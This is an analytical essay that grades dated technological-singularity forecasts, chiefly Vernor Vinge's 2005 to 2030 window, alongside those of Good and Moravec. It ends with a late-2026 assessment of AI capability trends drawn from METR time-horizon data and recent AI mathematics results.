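# Dated singularity forecasts by Vinge, Yudkowsky, de Garis and Goertzel

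## What a dated singularity forecast says and how it can be judged

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which greater-than-human intelligence emerges and then drives change faster than people can follow. Researchers have argued since the 1960s that it is possible, and several have predicted a year for it. Vernor Vinge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hugo de Garis and Ben Goertzel all did so between 1989 and the 2020s.

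Vinge was a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. He introduced the term "singularity" in 1983, as the philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* (2010), and in 1993 he forecast when the event would happen. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He published his dated forecasts from 1996 into the early 2000s. De Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist, tried to build artificial brains at laboratories in Japan, Belgium, the United States and China. In 1989 he began publishing on the arrival of vastly superhuman machines. Goertzel, an American AI researcher with a doctorate in mathematics, has founded companies and open-source projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with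 the general intellectual ability of a person. His dated forecasts run from the 2000s into the 2020s.

### Three events that share one word

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway change he expected to follow. Fast progress without superhuman intelligence did not qualify, and he wrote that it would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain, which would need no thinking machine.

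AGI is a lower bar. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, describe it as "human-comparable cognitive performance", a definition that doesn't depend on what the machine does next. Superhuman intelligence is above that level, but authors disagree about how far. Chalmers distinguishes AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human from superintelligence, which he places as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, in a 2012 chapter quoted in Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), require intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level.

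Judging a forecast also depends on how many abilities must be superhuman. One plainly isn't enough, since IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Vinge's 1993 paper doesn't list the abilities required. In a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, he described creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", which is a much harder test to pass.

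So a forecast of one of these events is not a forecast of the others. A prediction of AGI for 2030 could be correct even if the singularity came in 2060 or never. Chalmers thinks each further step, from human level to above it and from there to superintelligence, would probably come "soon after", but by that he means within decades. In the other direction, a forecast of greater-than-human intelligence implies AGI if it means a machine that beats people at everything, but not if it means a person with an enhanced brain. Lists of early predictions tend to blur these distinctions. Chalmers, for example, puts a forecast of human-level AI by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the same sentence as forecasts of a singularity.

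### Good's intelligence explosion

The argument that links these events comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and wartime cryptologist. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine would design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself, and those would do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make.

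Chalmers spells out the key step in the argument. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can build something better than anything they could build, and so better than itself. That seems right, but it leaves open how much better the next machine will be and how long it will take to build. Thorstad, a philosopher who rejects the singularity hypothesis, attacks the argument on these points. Good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because firms put vastly more labour and money into them. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole system. If an algorithm spends a tenth of its running time on steps that nobody can speed up, no improvement to the rest will make it more than ten times faster. A singularity in Vinge's sense requires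 both a first ultraintelligent machine and runaway improvement after it, and these objections concern only the runaway improvement, not the date of the first machine.

Good's argument doesn't imply a date, but he also gave one, writing that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down early AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, found three more dated predictions by Good. In 1959 Good guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

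In 1965 Good called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, so his forecast was a miss. It was a fairly mild one, because "more probable than not" covers any probability above 50%, and events with a 51% chance fail to happen almost half the time.

### From the brain to a calendar year

AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* traces Good's 1970 date partly to the number of neurons in the brain and the falling price of electronic components. Many later dates have the same origin, among them Vinge's and Yudkowsky's. The reasoning has four steps:

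1. Estimate how many operations per second the brain performs.
2. Plot how much computing power a fixed sum of money has bought in past decades, and extend the line.
3. Read off the year in which the line reaches the estimate for the brain. This is hardware parity.
4. Assume that software able to use the hardware arrives at about the same time.

The best-known worked version is by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, because biologists understand it unusually well and because robot vision programs do a similar job. A human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, some ten times per second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Moravec counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

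1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so the whole of it comes to:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100,000,000 MIPS

Next comes the trend. Moravec reported that the power available to a single AI program had reached 500 MIPS by 1998. Getting from there to 100 million MIPS takes a factor of 200,000, or between 17 and 18 doublings. He gave three doubling times for different periods: two years after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. At 12 months per doubling, parity falls in about 2016. At 18 months it falls in 2024, and at two years in 2033. Moravec's own answer was the 2020s, with the power of a brain in home computers before 2030. (The 500 MIPS machines of 1998 were not necessarily cheap ones. If a home computer had a quarter of that power, each of these dates moves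 back by two doublings.)

One attraction of the method is that even a large error in estimating the brain's power moves the forecast date by only a few years. If Moravec's estimate had been ten times too low, correcting it would delay the date by a little over three doublings, or five years at the 1980s pace. But estimates differed by much more than a factor of ten. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed. If they were right, the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, which at 18 months each delays parity to about 2042.

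Moravec's own estimate also rose over time. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls putting the brain at one trillion operations per second in the early 1970s, ten trillion in the mid-1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. The last increase came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. He checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, had a thirtieth of the computing power he assigned to the brain and played about as well as Kasparov. That fits his figure if Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Moravec called that efficiency plausible but had no independent measurement of it, so the check lends very little support.

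A forecast's date also depends on the price assumed for the machine. Moravec thought the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the power of a human mind, and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he set the threshold at a machine costing about $1,000, because he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person when real people cost so much less. If he had assumed that someone would, the same figures would have given a date near 2008.

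All of this concerns hardware, and the step to software is the weakest of the four. Moravec argued for it from the history of AI. From 1960 to 1990, he said, AI programs ran on machines of about 1 MIPS, and the field made little progress. Once researchers had more computing power, programs that read print and recognised speech began to work. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked him whether this meant one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Hanson's question is a good one because a correlation between computing power and progress doesn't show how much of the progress the computing power caused.

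Unlike Moravec, Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) raise the same worry more generally in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They distinguish "grind", where enough effort reliably gets the result, from insight, where someone has to have a new idea. Managers can often schedule grind, of which the steady improvement of chips is the standard example, but they can't schedule insight. Some forecasters who used hardware trends allowed for this by adding a delay. According to AI Impacts, David Waltz, writing in 1988, expected human-level hardware in 2017 and thought that human-level AI might take another twenty years. Vinge also expected the software to lag. Because hardware parity and AGI could arrive decades apart, forecasts of the two should be judged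 separately.

### Hits, misses and open cases

Forecasters date these events in four ways. Some give a window with an earliest and a latest year, as Vinge did with 2005 and 2030. Others give a single year, as Good did in 1962. A target date is the year by which someone intends to finish a project. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, is said to have started the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. A conditional forecast holds only if something else happens first, such as a government paying for the work.

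| Statement | Hit | Miss | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | The event happens between the two years | It happens too early, or the latest year ends without it | The latest year has not ended and the event has not happened |
| Single year | The event happens in that year, or within a margin the forecaster gave | The event comes outside the year and its margin, or not at all | The year and its margin have not ended and the event has not happened |
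| Target date | The project delivers by that year | The year ends without delivery | The year has not ended and the work continues |
| Conditional forecast | The condition holds and the event follows in time | The condition holds and the event does not follow in time | The condition may still come true, or the time since it came true has not run out |

A forecast's exact wording affects how it is graded, because "by 2021" allows any earlier year while "in 2021" does not. If a forecaster gave a year with no margin, saying how far off the date was is more informative than arguing about whether one year late counts. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers grade the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009, they allowed some slack by counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011.

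A forecast that comes true within a 25-year window deserves less credit than one that comes true within a five-year window, and a window can be so wide that it rules out almost nothing. In 1977 McCarthy said that human-level AI would take "five to 500 years", which leaves his forecast open until 2477.

A missed target shows that a project failed or ran late. It counts against the person's judgement as a forecaster only if they also said they expected to succeed, because people reasonably set goals they think they will probably miss.

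Some dated forecasts can't be graded, often because the predicted event is vague. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon may not have meant AGI, because in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Without that context, the quotation reads as a clearly failed forecast of AGI by 1980. The volunteers also could not reach a verdict in 11% of their assessments of Kurzweil's predictions, even though many of those predictions were quite specific.

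Armstrong and colleagues recommend looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that evidence could refute, and grading the words as written, without the author's later clarifications. An author's recollection can differ from the text. Moravec recalled in 2004 that by the end of the 1970s he had expected brain-like power in a supercomputer in about 20 years, given an effort on the scale of the weapons laboratories. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he forecast that computers would close the gap with the brain in ten years. He may have changed his mind by the end of the decade, but a reader who had only the recollection would grade the essay on the wrong date.

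A forecast is just as hard to judge when it depends on a condition that is never met. In 1974 Moravec estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the computing power of a brain in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. No such programme ever started, so the lack of such a machine in 1984 is not evidence for or against his forecast. When the condition is funding, supporters can also always say that the money was too little or came too late, unless the forecaster named a sum in advance.

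Good's 1959 guess has both problems. His 20-year estimate applied only if somebody built the "really useful artificial brain" within the next 100 years. The upper end of his range passed in 1989. If such a brain first appears between then and 2059, his date is wrong, but if none appears by 2059, the condition fails and the guess cannot be judged. A generous reader might count the guess as correct because of R1, a program that configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Good surely meant more than that, since he expected the machine to design its successors, but "really useful" is too vague to show how much more.

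## Vinge's 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030

Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He wrote in the abstract that "within thirty years", or by March 2023, "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly after.

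In the body of the paper, Vinge wrote that he believed greater-than-human intelligence would be created within the next thirty years, and that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. The forecast in the abstract is only about having the means to create such an intelligence, so it could come true even if nobody had yet built one. The two statements in the body also differ, since 2030 is 37 years after 1993. An arrival in 2027 would be too late for the first but within the window of the second. Vinge also remarked that he would be more comfortable looking at these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty. Taken literally, that figure of speech would put them in 2013, a little before the middle of his window.

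The 2005–2030 window is the fairest version of Vinge's forecast to judge him by, because he offered it as the precise one and later treated it that way. When McCauley (2009) quoted the abstract to him in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* and asked whether the world was still on track, Vinge repeated the window. He said he would be "surprised" by a date outside it but never gave a probability, so a reader can't tell whether he was 70% or 95% sure.

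Vinge gave calendar years because Charles Platt, a science-fiction writer and journalist, had complained that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for the last thirty years. A forecast of something "within thirty years" has no fixed deadline if people keep repeating it. Vinge called this a "relative-time ambiguity" and wanted to avoid it. Naming years answers only half of the complaint, because Platt was also pointing to a poor track record, which includes Good's 1965 forecast. Vinge quoted that forecast in the same paper without commenting on its date, although he would be surprised by a superhuman machine before 2005 and so must have thought Good would probably be wrong. Vinge's own forecast could be checked, but he gave no reason to think it would be more accurate than the earlier ones.

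### Four routes and one hardware trend

Vinge counted the variety of his four routes (computers, networks, human-machine links and biology) as a reason for confidence. The strength of that reason depends on whether the routes can fail separately. Suppose each had a 40% chance of success by 2030. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 87% (1 − 0.6⁴) if they were independent, but still 40% if all four succeeded or failed together.

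Vinge's own account puts the four routes closer to the second case, because improving computer hardware supports all of them. In 1993 he wrote that every route except the biological one depended largely on better hardware. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) republished the essay with his notes from 2003, and in one he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, though indirectly.

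Vinge was most hopeful about the routes that start from people, which he called intelligence amplification, though he set no dates for them. He thought they were very likely easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If so, some readers might say that superhuman intelligence had arrived by 1993, so the forecast depends heavily on what "superhuman" means. He also thought a brain implant carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge number of electrodes with great precision.

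Vinge said he based his forecast largely on the steady progress of computer hardware over the previous few decades, and he cited Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* for that trend. He didn't show a calculation, and the paper gives no doubling time, no year when hardware would match the brain, and no estimate of the brain's computing power that he endorses as his own. The closest it comes to a calculation is his report of an August 1992 workshop on "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks" at Thinking Machines Corporation, an American supercomputer maker.

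The workshop participants generally agreed that minds don't require biological tissue, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, or 2002 to 2032 counting from the workshop. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 closely matches that range. He didn't derive one from the other, but the resemblance probably isn't an accident, since he also relied on Moravec for the hardware trend.

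The more optimistic minority at the workshop thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, which at 18 months each would have brought parity with the brain by about 2007. If the other minority was right about the power of single neurons, parity would come decades later. Vinge wrote that in that case there might never be a singularity. Sustaining hardware progress for that long would require engineers to automate ever more complex design work. He thought they might fail, and that if they did, progress would level off in the early 2000s.

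Vinge thought the software for thinking machines would probably take "lots of false starts and experimentation", so that self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. This is hard to reconcile with his latest date of 2030. Moravec's range allowed for hardware parity as late as 2032, and the software would come later still, so someone who accepted the whole range shouldn't be surprised by an arrival after 2030. Vinge may have thought the far end of the range unlikely, or he may have expected intelligence amplification to come first, since a person with a good enough interface could become superhuman without any machine that matches a brain. He didn't say which, and the difference matters because 2030 is a considerably bolder limit for AI alone than for all four routes together.

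Vinge's forecast also didn't depend on government approval or on any particular project or grant. He argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the danger and feared it. In his view, each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

Vinge was less clear about what sort of mind would count. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. To illustrate, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would arrive at any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was about the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to life after the Singularity. Yet his 2005 to 2030 forecast referred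 only to "greater than human intelligence", which a human mind running a million times faster would seem to satisfy.

### Before 1993

Vinge had held the idea for decades before he put a date on it. In his story *Bookworm, Run!*, published in 1966, researchers raise a chimpanzee to human intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview with Blaschke, he recalled that the story mentions some of the consequences of such a change. He also told Blaschke that he first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon University, a year before it appeared in print. He met Moravec there. According to the interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Moravec agreed with everything except the word, because he intended to "ride that curve" himself and expected to understand what was going on.

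Vinge first published the idea in a short opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes a passage from the piece in which he wrote that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own". The passage gives no timeframe more specific than "soon".

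Vinge's stories are poor evidence of when he expected the Singularity, because a late singularity in one of them may only mean that the plot required it. He told Blaschke that the Singularity made realistic stories about the far future very hard to write, since their characters would be beyond his readers' understanding and his own. He worked around this by having a huge disaster knock civilisation back to a lower level of technology or, in *A Fire Upon the Deep* and *A Deepness in the Sky*, by dividing the galaxy into zones that limit how far technology can progress.

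### The commentators of 1998

Five years after the symposium, Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed for two weeks in September on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to overcome human limits through technology.

Most of the commentators said little about the dates. Vinge remarked that people he talked to usually doubted whether anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. The commentators mostly accepted that this was possible, but objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He partly conceded the point, saying he found a more "level-headed" view of superhumans increasingly plausible, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim.

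Alexander Chislenko, a transhumanist writer, came closest to attacking the hardware trend. He argued that people always fix on whichever quantity is growing fastest. They had earlier extrapolated population and then energy use, and growth in both had slowed. He also doubted what more computing power would achieve by itself. If programmers could model the intelligence of a small insect, he wrote, a machine a million times faster would give them a lot of very fast insects. Vinge agreed that people tend to fix on fast-growing quantities, but replied that computing power was different because it has a plausible connection with the creation of superhuman intelligence. That is a fair answer to Chislenko's first objection but not to his second, because faster hardware doesn't supply the missing software.

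Max More, a philosopher, accepted that human-level AI would eventually come but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and hadn't worked out how to make people smarter. In reply, Vinge described a future in which even human-level AI never arrives. He asked readers to imagine that nothing had happened by 2050 and that they had to explain why this had been obvious all along. His best explanation was a half-joking rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power.

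Under such a rule, exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in what software can do:

effectiveness = *k* × log₂(hardware power)

Each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount, *k*. A thousandfold improvement adds ten of these steps, and programmers would need another thousandfold improvement to gain the next ten. Vinge said he wasn't proposing this as a true principle, and admitted he hadn't defined "effectiveness". But it shows how hardware could improve as forecast without machines becoming superhuman. In his 2003 notes, Vinge said his original paper had missed this problem, the failure to master software complexity, and called it the strongest argument against the possibility of a singularity.

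In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) asked why Vinge expected superhuman AI within decades and unimaginable change within a few years after that. He observed that most thoughtful people would accept both over the next billion years. The only argument he could find for Vinge's timing was an analogy. Evolution adapts animals slowly, by trying things out in the real world. People adapt much faster because they can simulate possibilities in their heads. Machines will run such simulations faster still, so progress should speed up again.

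Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he had two objections. Progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although brains had not become faster. Since then, computers had become enormously faster, but the rate of progress had hardly changed. Both are good objections to a rapid runaway, but they don't count against Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, since a superhuman mind could appear in 2020 and then change the world slowly.

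Hanson's complaint that Vinge had no analysis to offer does apply to the 2005–2030 window. Vinge responded by reducing his position to two points: superhuman intelligence seemed a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for "another few years", and progress after it would be harder to understand than past progress. Neither point contains a date. Hanson then gave up, concluding that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon it would all happen but wasn't willing to elaborate on them or defend them. That seems fair. Vinge repeated the window for another twenty years, usually in a sentence or two, and added little to the reasons in his 1993 paper.

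In the same discussion, Vinge ranked the outcomes he would bet on, though he called the exercise foolish. He put a very fast transition through networks of many small devices first. He put no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity, second, ahead of intelligence amplification. A second-ranked outcome can have a probability of up to 50%, so the ranking doesn't contradict his 1993 forecast, but it suggests that he took failure seriously. He also suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs".

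### Sterling's talk in 2004

The American science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling was much less polite in a June 2004 talk in San Francisco for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. The foundation's summary of the talk, *The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole* (2004), includes Vinge's window and Sterling's comment that the Singularity was an end-of-history notion and, like most of those, was "showing its age". He said that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible, and that computer networks had grown wildly but water networks hadn't. He compared the idea to the dot-com bubble and said it had no business model.

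This is a weak argument against the dates, because Vinge had said that he would be surprised by a singularity before 2005, so he expected the world to still be intelligible in 2004. Sterling had a better point about definitions. He thought the whole idea rested on "this magic term 'intelligence'", and that people who don't define their terms can easily divide by zero and get an infinite result. The 1993 paper is open to this criticism. Vinge had given Blaschke a somewhat better definition the year before, describing beings smarter than humans "in every way we think of humans being smart and creative", but even that doesn't provide a test.

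Sterling also thought Vinge's phrase about a glut of technical riches was a great description of the present day. He was joking, but with a serious side, because Vinge had used the phrase to describe a world where the Singularity fails to happen. Sterling still said that Vinge had done a great thing, and that science-fiction writers do better to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate".

Sterling used the phrase "the Rapture of the Nerds" for people who wait passively for the Singularity, and journalists and friends raised the same comparison with Vinge. He responded in his 2010 talk at a conference on applied AI. By then, one of the routes to the Singularity he took most seriously was "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. Vinge (2010) said that if this resembled any religion, it was animism and not the apocalypse. He thought people could find religious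 analogies in every direction because technology had begun to touch the deepest questions about the mind. A resemblance to religion is not evidence for or against the date he forecast.

### Restatements from 1995 to 2018

Vinge didn't always give dates when he talked about the Singularity. In a 1995 *Wired* interview preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said only that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, smarter ones would be a small leap away. In a 1996 essay for the British national science-fiction convention, he wrote that he had argued elsewhere that computers would probably attain superhuman power "within the next thirty years". That phrase means 2023 if counted from 1993 and 2026 if counted from 1996, an ambiguity that Platt had earlier made him avoid. Both years fall within the 2005–2030 window, so the difference matters little here, but a forecast worded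 this way can move later each time it is repeated.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that he still thought the range of 2005 to 2030 "reasonable". That year he also told Blaschke that his opinions hadn't changed substantially, except about how likely each route to superhuman intelligence was.

When Vinge was 62, Peter Moon of *IDG Now!* interviewed him. According to a Hungarian account from about 2007, TTE's *2020 utan lesz okosabb a gep nalunk*, Vinge thought the Singularity could come at any moment after 2020, which would remove the first fifteen years of his forecast range. But the account is a second-hand summary in translation, and Vinge was soon repeating the old dates, so it is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

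In March 2008 he told Orban that progress towards the Singularity had gone along "without too many great surprises", but gave no years. They talked mostly about how fast the transition to superhuman intelligence would be. Vinge used the term "hard take-off" for a transition that takes about a hundred hours, and in his 2003 notes he had contrasted it with a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or even more than a century. Most of his friends thought a hard take-off very unlikely. He found it frightening but plausible, and mentioned the Slammer computer worm, which as he recalled had reached nearly every machine it could infect within about 20 minutes. The year of a hard take-off would be clear, but people could argue for decades about when a soft one began.

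In April 2009, Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge predicts singularity by 2030* quoted Vinge as saying that he would "personally be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030". That October, he told McCauley that the world was on track. He said that pure AI had been "in eclipse" while networks of small embedded computers were doing extremely well, but he thought the supercomputers of the 2010s might produce some interesting surprises. He also made the forecast conditional on there being no catastrophe such as nuclear war.

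The amendment was reasonable, because he made it two decades before the deadline and everyone would notice a nuclear war, so he couldn't use the exception to excuse an ordinary failure. He kept it from then on. In the 2010 talk, Vinge called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future, on the schedule he had given in 1993. He added that computers had reached petaflops speeds (a thousand trillion calculations per second) and that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's curve. Moravec had put the brain at about 100 trillion instructions per second. The units aren't strictly the same, but by that estimate the largest machines of 2010 had already overtaken the brain, and none of them was superhuman in Vinge's sense. He had expected software to lag, but from then on he could learn little from the hardware trend about how long the lag would be.

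In August 2011, Vinge told Ottinger (2011), in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, that "barring catastrophes such as world nuclear war", he would be surprised if the Singularity hadn't happened by 2030. Danaylov (2012) reported that a year later Vinge told John Moravec of Education Futures he was "still where I was in my 1993 essay". Danaylov wrote that Vinge still believed four pathways could lead to the Singularity by 2030.

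Vinge's wording shifted slightly over time. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if the event *occurred* after 2030, which, read strictly, leaves open the possibility that it never happens. Only the preceding sentence, about the next thirty years, committed him to its happening at all. From 2009 he said he would be surprised if it *hadn't happened* by 2030, which is a stronger claim because it also covers the possibility that it never happens.

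In April 2018, Vinge weakened his forecast again. In *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), an interview for the consulting firm Roland Berger's Think:Act Magazine, he said that if superhuman intelligence is possible, he would be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2030. He thought only a civilisation-ending catastrophe could prevent or postpone it. His latest year hadn't moved in a quarter of a century, so it was now twelve years away, not the thirty that Platt had complained about. But the condition that superhuman intelligence be possible was new. Vinge hadn't included it in 1993 when he wrote that superhuman intelligence would happen within thirty years, and it is much harder to check than the exception for catastrophes. If superhuman intelligence hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, a defender can say that it must be impossible, and only its arrival in some later year would show otherwise.

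## How Vinge's forecast stands in December 2026

Vinge's 1993 paper makes four claims that need separate grades: greater-than-human intelligence would not arrive before 2005, people would have the technological means to create it by March 2023, it would arrive by the end of 2030, and the human era would end shortly afterwards. The grades depend on which of his standards is applied. In 1993 he required only "greater-than-human intelligence". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) required creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

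| Claim | 1993 wording | 2007 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Not before 2005 | Hit | Hit |
| Technological means by March 2023 | Miss, though arguable | Clear miss |
| Arrival by the end of 2030 | Open, though some would already call it a hit | Open |
| Human era ends shortly afterwards | Open, or in trouble if the arrival has already happened | Open |

The 1993 wording is the fair standard for judging Vinge's forecast, because he wrote the stricter definition 14 years later. The stricter definition is still useful because it shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of definition.

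### The two dates that have passed

Nobody created a greater-than-human intelligence before 2005, so Vinge got his lower limit right. He deserves a little credit, because Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. But most people Vinge talked to in the 1990s doubted that anyone could build even a human-level mind, so they would have agreed that a greater one wouldn't arrive before 2005.

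The 2023 deadline is harder to grade because it concerns only the means. Normally, someone who has the means to do a thing could do it if they chose to, and by that standard the claim fails. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the growth from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year. Running that trend back two years, or about three and a half doublings, gives:

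60 minutes ÷ 2^3.5 ≈ 5 minutes

In March 2023 the best models could probably do about half of the software tasks that take a person five minutes, and nobody could have turned them into a superhuman intelligence just by deciding to.

Today's systems descend from neural networks that researchers were already training in 2023, so a more generous reader might say that the means existed then. By that standard, people had the means to reach the Moon in 1926, when Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket. At least one ingredient was also missing in 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links a clear speed-up on several measures to the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

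The size of Vinge's error depends on how superhuman intelligence is defined. If the AI of late 2026 already counts as greater than human, he was off by at most three and three-quarter years on a thirty-year forecast, which is a good result. If a superhuman mind must be better than humans at everything, nobody has yet shown that they have the means to create one, and the error is still growing.

### What AI can and cannot do

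The best case for calling current AI superhuman comes from mathematics. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. On 16 October 2026 an internal Claude model at the AI company Anthropic found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, as Anthropic (2026) reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. Ten days later OpenAI, a rival company, released its own refutation with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow (2026) discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. On 4 December OpenAI published one of its models' disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one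 sphere* (2026).

Machines have therefore solved problems that the best mathematicians could not. Deep Blue was also superhuman, but only at chess, so whether these results bear out Vinge's forecast of greater-than-human intelligence depends largely on how far the ability extends beyond mathematics.

AI capability extends a long way into software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

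The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. For one model released early in 2026, Cotra estimates a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applies to the newest figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

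Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The gains since March 2025 are all above that range, which makes them more impressive than the early ones.

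AI does much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at these tasks too, since METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests and rated models from a year earlier clearly below it.

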